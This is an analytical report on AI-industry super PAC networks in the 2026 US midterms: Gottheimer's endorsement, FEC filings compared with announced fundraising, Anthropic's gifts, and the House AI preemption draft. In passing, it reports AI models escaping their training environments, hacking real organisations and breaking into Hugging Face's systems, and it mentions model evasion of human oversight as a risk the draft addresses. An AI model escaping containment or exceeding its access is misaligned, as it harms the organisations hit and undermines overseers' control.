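Nobody has shown that Leading the Future asked her to change her answer. She may have decided on her own that she didn't want to offend a group that was advertising for her. Either way, she could have avoided an embarrassing story by saying nothing, as Menendez did when Transformer contacted his office. Gottheimer had even less reason to speak, because he had no primary opponent who could use the endorsement against him.

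### What the endorsement brought him

Tallies of the network's spending up to 26 October show money spent on four of the eight Democrats it endorsed in April and May, but none on Gottheimer.

| Democrat | District | Endorsement became public | Network's spending in support, to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yvette Clarke | New York 9 | April | $289,000 |
| Jimmy Gomez | California 34 | April | None listed |
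| Josh Gottheimer | New Jersey 5 | April | None listed |
| Sam Liccardo | California 16 | April | None listed |
| Suhas Subramanyam | Virginia 10 | April | None listed |
| Val Hoyle | Oregon 4 | May | $292,000 |
| Rob Menendez | New Jersey 8 | May | $638,000 |
| Ritchie Torres | New York 15 | May | $1.11 million |

Of the Democrats endorsed in April, only Clarke got advertising support, while all three members endorsed in May did. Hoyle's began immediately. A super PAC in the network disclosed $275,555 in spending for her on the day Axios reported the endorsement.

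A local report from 21 May supports the blank next to Gottheimer's name. *All of a sudden, the AI industry is spending big* (Fox, 2026) described the network's advertisements for Menendez as "the first big influx of AI money into a New Jersey House race", which rules out any large sum for Gottheimer in the six weeks after his endorsement became public.

Such tallies would not include help from Build American AI's issue advertisements or from the super PAC's donors giving personally to Gottheimer's campaign. Legal limits would keep those personal donations small compared with what the network spent on Menendez.

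*Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) describes Guardrails Alliance as a super PAC that targets both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. The group's web page gives a more dramatic impression. It shows the eight Democrats in the table above and, beneath them, the figure "$18.7M", labelled "Spent on endorsed candidates so far".

By late October, the eight had received only about $2.3 million of this money between them. The page's spending figures come from the filings of both Think Big and American Mission, so the larger sum probably includes spending on Republicans and perhaps on the campaign against Bores.

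The same page calls Gottheimer "a reliable opponent of AI safety legislation" without naming any bill he opposed. It labels its jokes as editorial and says everything else is "on the record", so this would be a factual claim. His known record doesn't support it. In June 2025, his office announced a bill he sponsored that would have the National Security Agency write a security "playbook" for advanced AI. The bill only partly answers the accusation, because it deals with protecting AI from foreign adversaries rather than with harm AI could do to people. Even so, the accusation needs at least one vote or bill to support it.

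Gottheimer also had little use for advertising in the spring. He was unopposed in the Democratic primary on 2 June, according to Fox 5 New York's *New Jersey primary election 2026* (2026). An advertisement before then could not have changed the result, though it could have improved his image.

In November, Gottheimer faced a Republican in a district he had won by about 11 points in 2024. By then, his business support went well beyond the AI industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also endorsed him on 28 October, six days before the election (*U.S. Chamber Endorses Rep. Josh Gottheimer for New Jersey's Fifth Congressional District*, 2026).

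The endorsement may have been worth more to him as insurance against hostile advertising, though he had little need of it in 2026 because he was a popular incumbent with no primary opponent to benefit from such ads. Leading the Future's network had already spent more than $2.4 million against Bores by 9 April, according to Shaw. A member whom the network has publicly endorsed can be fairly confident that it will not spend against him, at least in the same election.

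### Rob Menendez, a few miles away

Menendez represents New Jersey's 8th district, which includes part of Jersey City. Leading the Future endorsed him in early May. Less than two weeks later Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic candidates, reported $661,899 in spending to support him. (The later tally in the table puts the total slightly lower.)

Unlike Gottheimer, Menendez had a primary opponent, Mussab Ali, a former president of Jersey City's school board. Fox wrote that the race looked winnable for a challenger on paper, because Menendez had struggled to win his party's nomination in 2024 and part of the district is very progressive. But Menendez had since won over many of his former critics, and Ali had raised little money. "I don't need any of the outside groups to beat Mussab," Menendez had said in March.

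Whether each man had an opponent explains some of the difference between them, but the network also advertised for Democrats who were almost certain to win, and not for Gottheimer. Think Big spent nearly $300,000 on Hoyle, who won her primary with 78% of the vote, and hundreds of thousands on Rep. Jimmy Panetta of California, who, according to Fox, did not seem to face serious competition in either the primary or the general election.

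Menendez's seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee may be part of the reason. The committee has some jurisdiction over AI policy and would probably handle a bill to override state laws. Clarke, the only April endorsee to get money, also sits on it. Gottheimer's commission can write proposals for Democrats but cannot vote on a bill. The pattern doesn't always hold, because Hoyle and Torres got money without being on the committee.

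The network's money does not seem to have bought Menendez's agreement. While Think Big was advertising for him, his own campaign ran an advertisement blaming "AI data centers" for high electricity prices. His campaign manager, Ryan Eustace, said that Menendez had led legislation to hold AI companies accountable and that he "has no responsibility for what an independent expenditure does". The claim about responsibility is legally correct, provided the campaign and Think Big did not coordinate.

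Ali replied that Menendez was "inviting MAGA-aligned dark money forces to bail him out". Ali offered no evidence of an invitation, and "dark money" is the wrong term because Think Big gets its funds from Leading the Future, which must disclose its donors. He correctly pointed out that some of those donors have close ties to Trump's political operation.

Menendez won the primary. CNBC reported that by the summer only one candidate Leading the Future had backed, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Think Big's advertisements may have made little difference to Menendez's result, since he was already the favourite before they ran, but they gave his opponent something to talk about. The cheaper endorsement of Gottheimer could not do that because he had no opponent.

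### Why the group would endorse him

An endorsement costs a super PAC almost nothing, so Leading the Future did not need a very good reason to endorse Gottheimer and the four other Democrats. Several reasons are plausible, though some have more evidence behind them than others.

Gottheimer and Leading the Future both say they want one set of national rules for AI, but they disagreed about the most prominent plan for creating them. That plan, the White House framework, asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws" that the administration considered too burdensome (Kim and O'Brien, 2026, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*). Build American AI supported the framework, according to Transformer, while Gottheimer criticised it in a March statement from his office.

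Leading the Future and Gottheimer agreed that Congress should write national rules but disagreed about how strict those rules must be on companies before states lose their own powers. The group may still have found his position close enough. The industry can negotiate with a Democrat who will accept preemption on certain terms, unlike one who rejects it outright.

Yet the group endorsed Hoyle even though she had attacked the effort to put preemption into the 2025 defence bill, an effort the group had supported. If her view of preemption was not decisive, Gottheimer's may not have been either.

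The best-supported explanation for the endorsements is that Leading the Future wanted a bipartisan image. Vlasto said the group wanted a broad coalition, and its choices fit that aim. Clarke has proposed new regulations, Hoyle had opposed preemption and Menendez was campaigning against data centres. A group that wanted only reliable votes for light regulation would have picked other people.

Leading the Future also has a practical reason to support Democrats. It was spending heavily on Republicans that spring, and critics could more easily describe it as an arm of Trump's party if its list included no well-known Democrats. Public First Action has a similar incentive to support Republicans, and its $15 million project for Republican lawmakers served that purpose. In April Leading the Future's other co-leader, Zac Moffatt, told Fox News that success in earlier primaries had allowed the group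 to "expand our footprint" and support more candidates who favour a national framework.

Endorsing safe incumbents makes a political group look successful. CNBC reported in the summer that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to come. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Such figures can impress donors and worry other politicians, but a group can improve them by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway. Gottheimer was unopposed, which made him as safe a choice as any. It is unclear whether CNBC's count includes members who got an endorsement but no money, so he may not have added to the total.

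Gottheimer was one of three House Democrats leading their party's commission on AI policy, and a group trying to influence that policy would want to be on good terms with him. The timing also fits, since the commission was only four months old. But the other four endorsees were not among its co-chairs, and his reputation as a moderate who gets on with business could have earned him the endorsement anyway. His role on the commission probably made him more attractive to the group, but there is no direct evidence that it was the reason he was chosen.

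Campaign finance critics often argue that donors spend on safe incumbents to gain access to them. This theory fits Gottheimer's race, where outside help could hardly affect the result, but supporting evidence, such as records of meetings after the endorsement, is missing. Companies could also expect a hearing without endorsing him, through the commission's regular briefings, which his office had announced when he joined it.

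Leading the Future may have endorsed Gottheimer in response to Public First Action, the rival network that had advertised in his district in February, to show him that the industry's side could be friendly too. Only the order of events supports this explanation. It is no better supported than the claim that the February advertisements caused his criticism of the White House in March.

Gottheimer continued to call for AI regulation after the endorsement. On 4 August he called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI", especially for national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. He cited recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. He also supported "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the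 Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He could still vote to preempt state laws if he thought the federal rules were strict enough, which was the condition he had set in March.

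## The money reported in April 2026 and after

Leading the Future reported to the FEC on 15 April 2026 that it had received $25 million since January and still held $51.1 million. The same day, 14 groups asked Gottheimer and four other Democrats to reject its support.

Leading the Future and Public First both announced fundraising totals that spring that were far larger than any in their FEC reports. A treasurer signs each report and can face penalties if it is false, a risk that press statements don't carry. The announced totals may be accurate, but outsiders can check only part of them.

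### Leading the Future's first-quarter report

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March lists one donor payment, $25 million given on 11 February by A16Z Capital Management, a company belonging to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Two further entries attribute $12.5 million of it to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, because FEC rules treat a gift from a partnership as also coming from its partners. The same $25 million is therefore listed twice, once under the company and once split between the founders.

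News articles therefore described the donor differently. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) credited the two men, while Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* credited the firm and its founders together. Both descriptions fit the report, but adding the firm's $25 million to the founders' $12.5 million each gives $50 million, twice what the group received.

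The group's only other income that quarter was $225,222 in bank interest. It paid out $13.4 million:

- $5 million to Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic candidates, on 24 February
- $5 million to American Mission, its affiliate for Republicans, on the same day
- $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, on 4 March
- about $352,000 for running costs such as consultants, lawyers and insurance

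The parent committee reported no independent expenditures. Its affiliates buy the advertising, so someone who read only the parent committee's report could conclude that the network had not run any ads.

The Florida committee was new to outsiders. The Tech Oversight Project, which organised the letter to the five Democrats, pointed it out on the day of the filing and presumed it would spend on the governor's race, where the network was backing Byron Donalds. The committee is not a federal one, so FEC records show the $3 million it received but not what it did with the money.

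### The missing $64 million

In April the network also said it had raised $15 million in the first quarter and $140 million for the whole election cycle, according to Benzinga, which cited CNBC. The quarterly figure is $10 million lower than the sum in the FEC report, and the overall figure is much higher than the reports support.

The mismatch goes back to 2025. When Leading the Future launched in August, it said it had more than $100 million "committed", and Fortune reported this as a "$100 million super PAC network". In January 2026 the group said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left, according to NOTUS.

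The FEC reports for 2025 show less than half as much money coming in. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December lists $50.1 million in contributions. A16Z Capital Management gave $25 million on 22 August, again divided equally between the two founders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each on 12 September, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The affiliates raised another $750,000 from outside donors: $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway for Think Big and $250,000 from Joe Lonsdale's company for American Mission. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives nearly the same total, $50.8 million, and puts the committees' combined cash at $49.6 million.

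Adding the $25 million from February brings the network's contributions to about $75.9 million, which is $64 million short of the announced $140 million.

Published tallies of the money reported in filings also differ slightly, mostly because they include different things. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) gives $75.54 million, including interest, for Leading the Future alone. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives $80.8 million for the network, but the donations it lists add up to only $75.9 million. The extra $5 million appears to be a transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big that the page counts twice.

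Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, is the most obvious place to look for the missing $64 million, since it does not report its donors to the FEC. State committees could hold some of it too. The network may also have counted pledges that donors had not yet paid.

The January announcement allows a rough test of these explanations. If the network had received all $125 million and had $70 million left, it had spent $55 million by the end of December. The super PACs' reports account for only about $1.5 million of that. Either Build American AI and any state committees had spent more than $50 million in under five months, or the $125 million included pledges. Axios had reported in 2025 that Build American AI would spend "millions" on its campaign, which suggests far less than $50 million. If the nonprofit had spent $10 million by then, for example, about $44 million of the announced total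 would have been pledges.

The first-quarter figures also suggest that the January total included pledges. The network said it had raised $15 million that quarter, but Leading the Future alone received $25 million. The simplest explanation is that the January total already included at least $10 million of the February payment. The Tech Oversight Project raised this possibility on 15 April, saying it was unclear whether the founders' money was "additional" or related to earlier commitments.

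Counting pledges can be honest, and "committed" described them fairly at the launch. "Raised" is more misleading because most readers would think the money had arrived.

Later FEC reports show almost no donors paying pledges to the super PACs, which suggests that such pledges don't explain most of the gap. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that by 30 June Leading the Future had raised no money beyond the $75 million it already had. Citation Needed's list of the network's top donors, as it stood in early December, includes no gift after 11 February. Donors may have paid the rest to the nonprofit or not paid it at all.

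Build American AI's annual return to the IRS should eventually narrow this down, since it has to state how much the nonprofit raised in total. It will not have to name the donors publicly. The only federal trace of the nonprofit's income so far is a $500,000 donation from Leading the Future in October 2025. (NOTUS's wording suggests that the donation was $5 million, but the FEC report shows $500,000.)

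### Four donors and a shrinking balance

The two Brockmans and the two Andreessen Horowitz founders account for $75 million of the $75.9 million in the filings, or 99%.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | None listed | $12.5 million |
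| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | None listed | $12.5 million |
| Ron Conway | $500,000 | None listed | $500,000 |
| Joe Lonsdale's company | $250,000 | None listed | $250,000 |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | None listed | $100,000 |

The launch release described the group as the work of "leading AI companies and innovators". Perplexity, the only AI company on the list, gave about 0.13% of the money.

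After April the network relied on money it already had. Leading the Future transferred another $20 million to its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, and its Republican affiliate, American Mission, and ended June with $31.5 million. Its transfers to the two since December 2025 totaled $40 million, split equally. Think Big also paid for the campaign against Alex Bores in New York, so the equal split does not mean equal spending on the two parties.

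The whole network still had $34 million in the autumn, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of FEC records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Citation Needed's page lists the network's remaining cash as $0, which cannot be right. The same page puts the network's independent expenditures for the entire cycle at $37.6 million, about half of what the donors gave.

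The network also added Building the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour data centres. It started advertising in mid-October. Citation Needed lists $2.5 million in spending by the super PAC and no money raised from donors, so the money presumably came from elsewhere in the network.

### Public First's $50 million

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, told Axios that the group had more than $50 million on hand in April. That would put it roughly level with Leading the Future, which had $51.1 million. But according to FEC reports, the three super PACs in Public First Action's network held only about $2.8 million in total on 31 March: $1.3 million in Defending Our Values, about $1 million in Jobs and Democracy, and just under $500,000 in Public First.

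Carson's figure could still be correct. The network keeps most of its money in the nonprofit and moves it to a super PAC when it wants to spend on a race. In the second quarter Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC for Democrats, but Jobs and Democracy ended June with only about $1.3 million, according to Axios. A small balance in one of these super PACs is therefore a poor guide to what it can spend the next month.

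On 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, Axios reported. Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending to defeat candidates who wanted regulation. The fundraising claim is consistent with Carson's April figure, since it implies the group had raised about $60 million by 20 June. But both figures come from the group itself, and no filing covers the nonprofit's accounts.

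The group also did not say who had given $20 million in ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first donation in February. If so, one or more other, undisclosed donors gave as much as Anthropic had.

| | Announced by the group | Shown in FEC reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future network** | | |
| Raised in 2025 | $125 million | $50.9 million |
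| On hand, 31 December 2025 | $70 million | $49.6 million |
| Raised, January–March 2026 | $15 million | $25 million |
| Raised in all by 31 March 2026 | Over $140 million | $75.9 million |
| On hand, 31 March 2026 (main super PAC only) | No separate figure | $51.1 million |
| On hand, 30 June 2026 (main super PAC only) | No separate figure | $31.5 million |
| **Public First network** | | |
| On hand, spring 2026 | Over $50 million | $2.8 million in three super PACs |
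| Raised in all by 30 June 2026 | Over $80 million | At least $3.9 million from individuals |
| Anthropic's gifts to the nonprofit by July 2026 | $40 million | No report required |

Named donors account for $75.9 million of Leading the Future's announced $140 million, or 54%. Public First's known donations are Anthropic's first gift and individual donations to the Public First super PAC, which total about $24 million of the announced $80 million, or 30%. By this measure, the industry's side was more open about its donors. But the amounts without a known donor are close, at about $64 million for Leading the Future and $56 million for Public First.

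Larger amounts of Public First's unexplained money also went into elections through transfers that outsiders can trace. By 30 September, the super PAC Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million, including $15.4 million from Public First Action, according to Transformer. It had $670,390 left. The original source of about three-quarters of the money it raised is therefore not publicly known.

Leading the Future, which names its donors, has reported one donation to its nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not name its own. This arrangement hides what the money pays for more than where it came from. Build American AI may have other donors.

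### The limits on Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February. It said the money would support public education about AI, promote safeguards and help keep America ahead. It also listed policies that the nonprofit would support:

- rules that require developers to be open about how they manage their models' risks
- a federal framework for AI, with no preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards"
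- controls on exports of AI chips
- regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

The February announcement did not mention a ban on using the money for elections. It said that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side and that Public First Action was "working to fill that gap". A reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic was funding an election fund to rival Leading the Future's.

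When Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July, it wrote that neither donation could be used to help or hurt a candidate at any level of government (Anthropic, 2026). Its policy requests had become stricter. It now wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine companies that behaved unsafely, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe.

Taken literally, the limit covers more than independent expenditures, because an issue advertisement can also influence an election. Public First Action's February advertisements could have made Gottheimer more or less popular before he faced voters. But they were plainly about policy, so Anthropic and the group could reasonably have treated them as allowed. Anthropic did not explain in its announcements who decides such cases or what happens if the group breaks the rule.

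By 30 September the nonprofit had given two super PACs $16.4 million, of which $15.4 million went to Jobs and Democracy and $1 million to Public First. By its own account, it had raised at least $60 million from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June. That was more than enough to cover both amounts, so the transfers are not evidence that Anthropic's money went to the super PACs.

Even so, Anthropic's money may have made more election spending possible, both by freeing other donations for campaigns and by raising the amount the group that received it could spend on them. Campaigning cannot be a 501(c)(4)'s main activity, so the more such a group spends on education, the more it can spend on candidates. Build American AI's issue advertising could also allow it to spend more on candidates.

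### Gifts from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's limits apply to the company's donations, not its employees'. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the second quarter. Five other Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million in June. The six supplied 93% of the $3.4 million the committee received that quarter.

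Public First kept little of this money and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy in May and June, when that super PAC was spending heavily to support Bores. Anthropic could truthfully say that its own gifts were not for elections, while its chief executive and staff were paying for a super PAC's work in an election.

OpenAI's position is similar. The company is not among Leading the Future's listed donors, but its president and his wife gave $25 million. That is 25 times Amodei's gift and about eight times what Amodei and his five colleagues gave that quarter. Calling Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC" is the same kind of simplification as calling Public First "Anthropic's". Anthropic's connection is stronger in one respect, since the company itself has given $40 million to the nonprofit at the centre of the network.

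The Washington Examiner made a smaller version of this mistake when it reported that Public First had received $5,000 from "Anthropic rival OpenAI". The donor was an OpenAI employee. An employee of Google DeepMind gave $250,000. These gifts are some evidence for Carson's claim that people at rival AI companies had donated to his side, although he was speaking about the nonprofit and these donors gave to the super PAC.

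Donations from individuals then nearly stopped. Transformer reports that Public First had received $4.9 million by 30 September, the same total as at the end of June, and had $478,562 left.

### Other groups with money to spend

Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, also entered the campaign that spring. Axios reported in April that the group planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. That test is narrower than Leading the Future's stated one, which requires support for a national framework but not specifically for the president's. Gottheimer, who had called the White House's framework "a half-measure", would probably have received a low score from Innovation Council Action.

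The council's super PAC started at the end of March with no money and had spent nothing, according to an FEC filing that the Tech Oversight Project cited on 15 April. The Tech Oversight Project took this as a sign that Sacks had not "put his money where his mouth is". But the super PAC was only a couple of weeks old, and most have little to report so soon. The nonprofit could also have had money that would not appear in FEC reports.

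Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that mocked Leading the Future's endorsements, was another newcomer. Democratic organisers founded it, and technology workers fund it. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June, according to Axios, a little over 1% of what Leading the Future had then.

Some of the industry's money went to state politics, where legislators write the laws that preemption would override. Meta set up super PACs to support AI-friendly candidates for state office. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that by August super PACs on both sides of the argument over regulation were putting money into state elections. Totals based only on FEC data can miss such spending, as they miss the money that went through American Mission Florida.

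In September, Campaign Legal Center estimated that AI developers and a few individuals had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms. Named gifts to the Leading the Future and Public First networks, including both of Anthropic's, total about $120 million, so the estimate must also include gifts to other groups or money that donors had announced but that did not appear in any filing. Campaign Legal Center lists OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as donors, though neither is on Leading the Future's donor list.

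## The House AI bill of June 2026 and the members the networks had backed

On 4 June 2026, two days after the New Jersey primary, Gottheimer had to take a position on an actual preemption bill. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override some state AI laws for three years and put new federal duties on AI developers. Sponsors publish a discussion draft to get comments before introducing a bill, so members could support or oppose this one without casting a vote.

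Trahan's name on the draft mattered because Republicans needed Democratic votes to get a bill through the Senate. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes her as bringing "bipartisan legitimacy" to Obernolte's effort. Both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but neither has a leadership role there.

### Duties for developers

The draft's strictest rules covered companies that develop "frontier" models, the most advanced kind, and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each would have to publish a framework for handling "catastrophic risk". According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would have to explain how the company secured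 any unpublished model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and responded to serious incidents. It would also have to cover the company's internal use of its models, including the chance that a model would get around human oversight.

A company that writes its own safety framework can comply by writing a weak one. The draft addressed this by requiring large developers to hire an "independent verification organisation" to audit them twice a year. The auditor would check whether the company had obeyed the law and whether its framework was good enough. It could report violations to the federal and state attorneys general, and would have to do so if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued.

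The draft would give smaller frontier developers lighter duties. They would have to publish reports about their models and tell the government about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days but within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. The draft would also protect employees and contractors of AI companies who reported violations.

Much of this depended on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI would license the auditors, receive their findings, order extra audits and collect the incident reports. It would also test American and foreign AI systems and write voluntary security standards. The draft would establish the office in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, although Congress would still have to fund it in a spending bill.

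The developers' main duties, CAISI's powers and the preemption of state laws would all expire after three years. If Congress then did nothing, states could regulate model development again, but the federal audits would end.

### Which state laws would survive

The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and defines development as what a developer does before releasing the model. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI after its release. Laws that apply to everyone, such as consumer protection law, would also remain in force.

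| State law | Under the June draft |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Overridden, with similar federal duties in their place |
| California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data | Overridden |
| Part of California's SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content | Overridden |
| Laws on companion chatbots and on businesses' use of chatbots | Left standing |
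| Laws of general application | Left standing |

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier safety laws, but Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing and preempting them. The term "federalize" is partly fair, because the federal duties borrowed heavily from those laws and state attorneys general could help enforce them. The draft went further on audits than two of the three state laws, since only the Illinois law required them.

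The line between developing a model and using it is less clear than it looks in the table. If a state required chatbots to respond safely to suicidal teenagers, the rule would apply to a released product, but a company might have to change how it trains the model to comply. A developer could then argue in court that the law regulates development. Opponents of the draft warned that it would preempt more in practice than its sponsors intended.

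Some critics overstated what the draft would do. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft left most such laws alone and required audits in return for those it removed. Her objection that the draft turned a state floor into a "federal ceiling" is stronger, because for three years no state could have set stricter rules for developers, however quickly the technology changed.

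### The networks' positions

Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, called the preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". He was speaking as president of his other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had started its Massachusetts campaign earlier that week. The two organisations are legally separate, so his statement is good evidence of his own view but not a formal position of the network.

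The draft also gave Public First Action some of what it said it wanted. The group opposed preemption without a strong federal standard, and the draft's twice-yearly audits, backed by fines of $1 million a day, were a fairly strong one. Carson evidently did not think they were enough to justify three years without new state laws on development.

Leading the Future had been asking for a national framework since its launch, and the draft offered one that a Democrat had helped write. It is less clear whether the group liked the terms. Transformer had found in May that the group had not endorsed any specific bill, and Roll Call's report on the draft quotes neither the group nor its nonprofit, Build American AI. The closest the report comes to an industry view is the response from NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. NetChoice welcomed the effort in general, but its policy director,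 Patrick Hedger, objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets.

Leading the Future's donors had reason to feel much the same way. Preemption would free AI developers from separate state rules, while the audits would cost the largest of them money and let outsiders judge their safety work. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was also sceptical of strict requirements for companies. Days before the draft came out, President Trump signed an order that made federal reviews of new frontier models voluntary.

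The draft is a poor test of loyalty to either network because a Democrat might have opposed it to protect state laws, which would please Public First, or to stop the audits, which might please some of Leading the Future's donors.

### The commission's statement

Within hours of the draft's release, Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee said in a joint statement as co-chairs of the House Democratic AI commission that they did not support the draft "as it currently stands". They thanked Obernolte and Trahan for working across party lines but said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Gottheimer's office.

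The phrase about the moment suggests that the co-chairs found the draft too weak. They also said that many of the groups they had consulted agreed it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". That is unusually harsh criticism of a draft whose sponsors were asking for comments, particularly since it included the co-chairs' own work. The draft absorbed 12 existing bills, according to DLA Piper. Two were Lieu's, one was Foushee's, and Gottheimer had helped lead a fourth, the Liquid Cooling for AI Act.

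Gottheimer had said in March that preemption made sense only if federal law effectively replaced what states had built. The June draft came much closer to that than the White House framework he was criticising then. It had binding rules for frontier models, plans to measure AI's effect on jobs, money for AI education and penalties for using AI to impersonate federal officials, all of which matched concerns he had raised. He could still reasonably have said it fell short, because it overrode California's law on training data and would expire after three years. But his March position alone does not explain why he rejected the draft even as a starting point.

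The commission's role may explain more. The co-chairs said they had spent "months" working with colleagues, companies, unions and academics on AI policy. Then a Democrat from outside the commission's leadership published a 269-page alternative with a Republican. If other Democrats had supported it, the commission would have had much less influence over the party's position.

Unions also opposed the draft. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants gave it a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. House Democrats depend on unions for money, volunteers and endorsements. The Congressional Labor Caucus had written to the co-chairs in March.

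### Foushee's primary

Foushee, who signed the statement with Gottheimer, had received far more help from one of the AI networks than he had. The Public First network spent about $1.6 million supporting her in the Democratic primary on 3 March. Her district, which includes Durham and Chapel Hill, is safely Democratic. Her main opponent, Durham County commissioner Nida Allam, ran to her left and had lost to her in 2022.

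Foushee won narrowly, so the $1.6 million of advertising could have made the difference, though nobody can show that it did. The money also gave Allam a line of attack.

Public First's choice of Foushee looks a lot like Leading the Future's choice of Gottheimer. Both were incumbents and co-chairs of the commission who were helping to write the Democrats' AI policy, and each network would benefit from being on good terms with the commission. Any question about what Leading the Future hoped to get by endorsing Gottheimer also applies to Public First's much more expensive support for Foushee.

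Their circumstances were otherwise quite different. Foushee needed help and got it, so if outside support makes politicians grateful, she had more reason to be grateful than Gottheimer, who didn't need help and is known to have received only an endorsement.

### Where the backed members stood

Two other House Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined Trahan in releasing the draft. Leading the Future had endorsed Subramanyam in April. Sam Liccardo, another April endorsee, had earlier balked at the preemption terms and did not join.

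On 23 July the six members who had released the draft introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on that draft. The table includes the bill because sponsoring it gave members another chance to show their support.

| Member | Support from a network | The June draft | Sponsored the July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Gottheimer | Leading the Future (endorsement) | Opposed it | No |
| Valerie Foushee | Public First (about $1.6 million) | Opposed it | No |
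| Suhas Subramanyam | Leading the Future (endorsement) | Joined its release | Yes |
| Sam Liccardo | Leading the Future (endorsement) | Had balked at its preemption terms; did not join | No |
| Yvette Clarke | Leading the Future (endorsement and $289,000) | Did not join | No |
| Jimmy Gomez | Leading the Future (endorsement) | Did not join | No |

Clarke and Gomez, like most House Democrats, put their names to neither text, but that does not mean they opposed them. Clarke's position matters more because she sits on Energy and Commerce. She had her own reasons to want something different, since the June draft did little about the uses of AI that her own bill covers, such as decisions about housing and credit, although it would have left states free to regulate them.

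### Whether the support explains the positions

The commission's statement contradicts the simplest version of the theory that backing buys positions. A member endorsed by Leading the Future and a member whom Public First had spent $1.6 million supporting signed it on the same day. Lieu also signed it.

By June, Leading the Future had endorsed eight House Democrats, and one of them, Subramanyam, joined the release of the draft. Two of the 200 or so other House Democrats also joined. That makes endorsed members about 12 times as likely to join, but the whole difference depends on Subramanyam, because without him their rate would have been zero.

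Subramanyam might also have joined anyway, since his background in technology policy and his district's data centres could explain his interest in a federal AI law. Leading the Future probably endorsed him partly for the same reasons.

His next actions were inconsistent with working for light regulation. He called the risks from frontier models a "four-alarm fire" and the July bill "not perfect" and "only the first step", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In August, after an OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he pushed to make the bill stricter by adding language on keeping models contained. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that he also wanted a committee to take up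 the bill in September.

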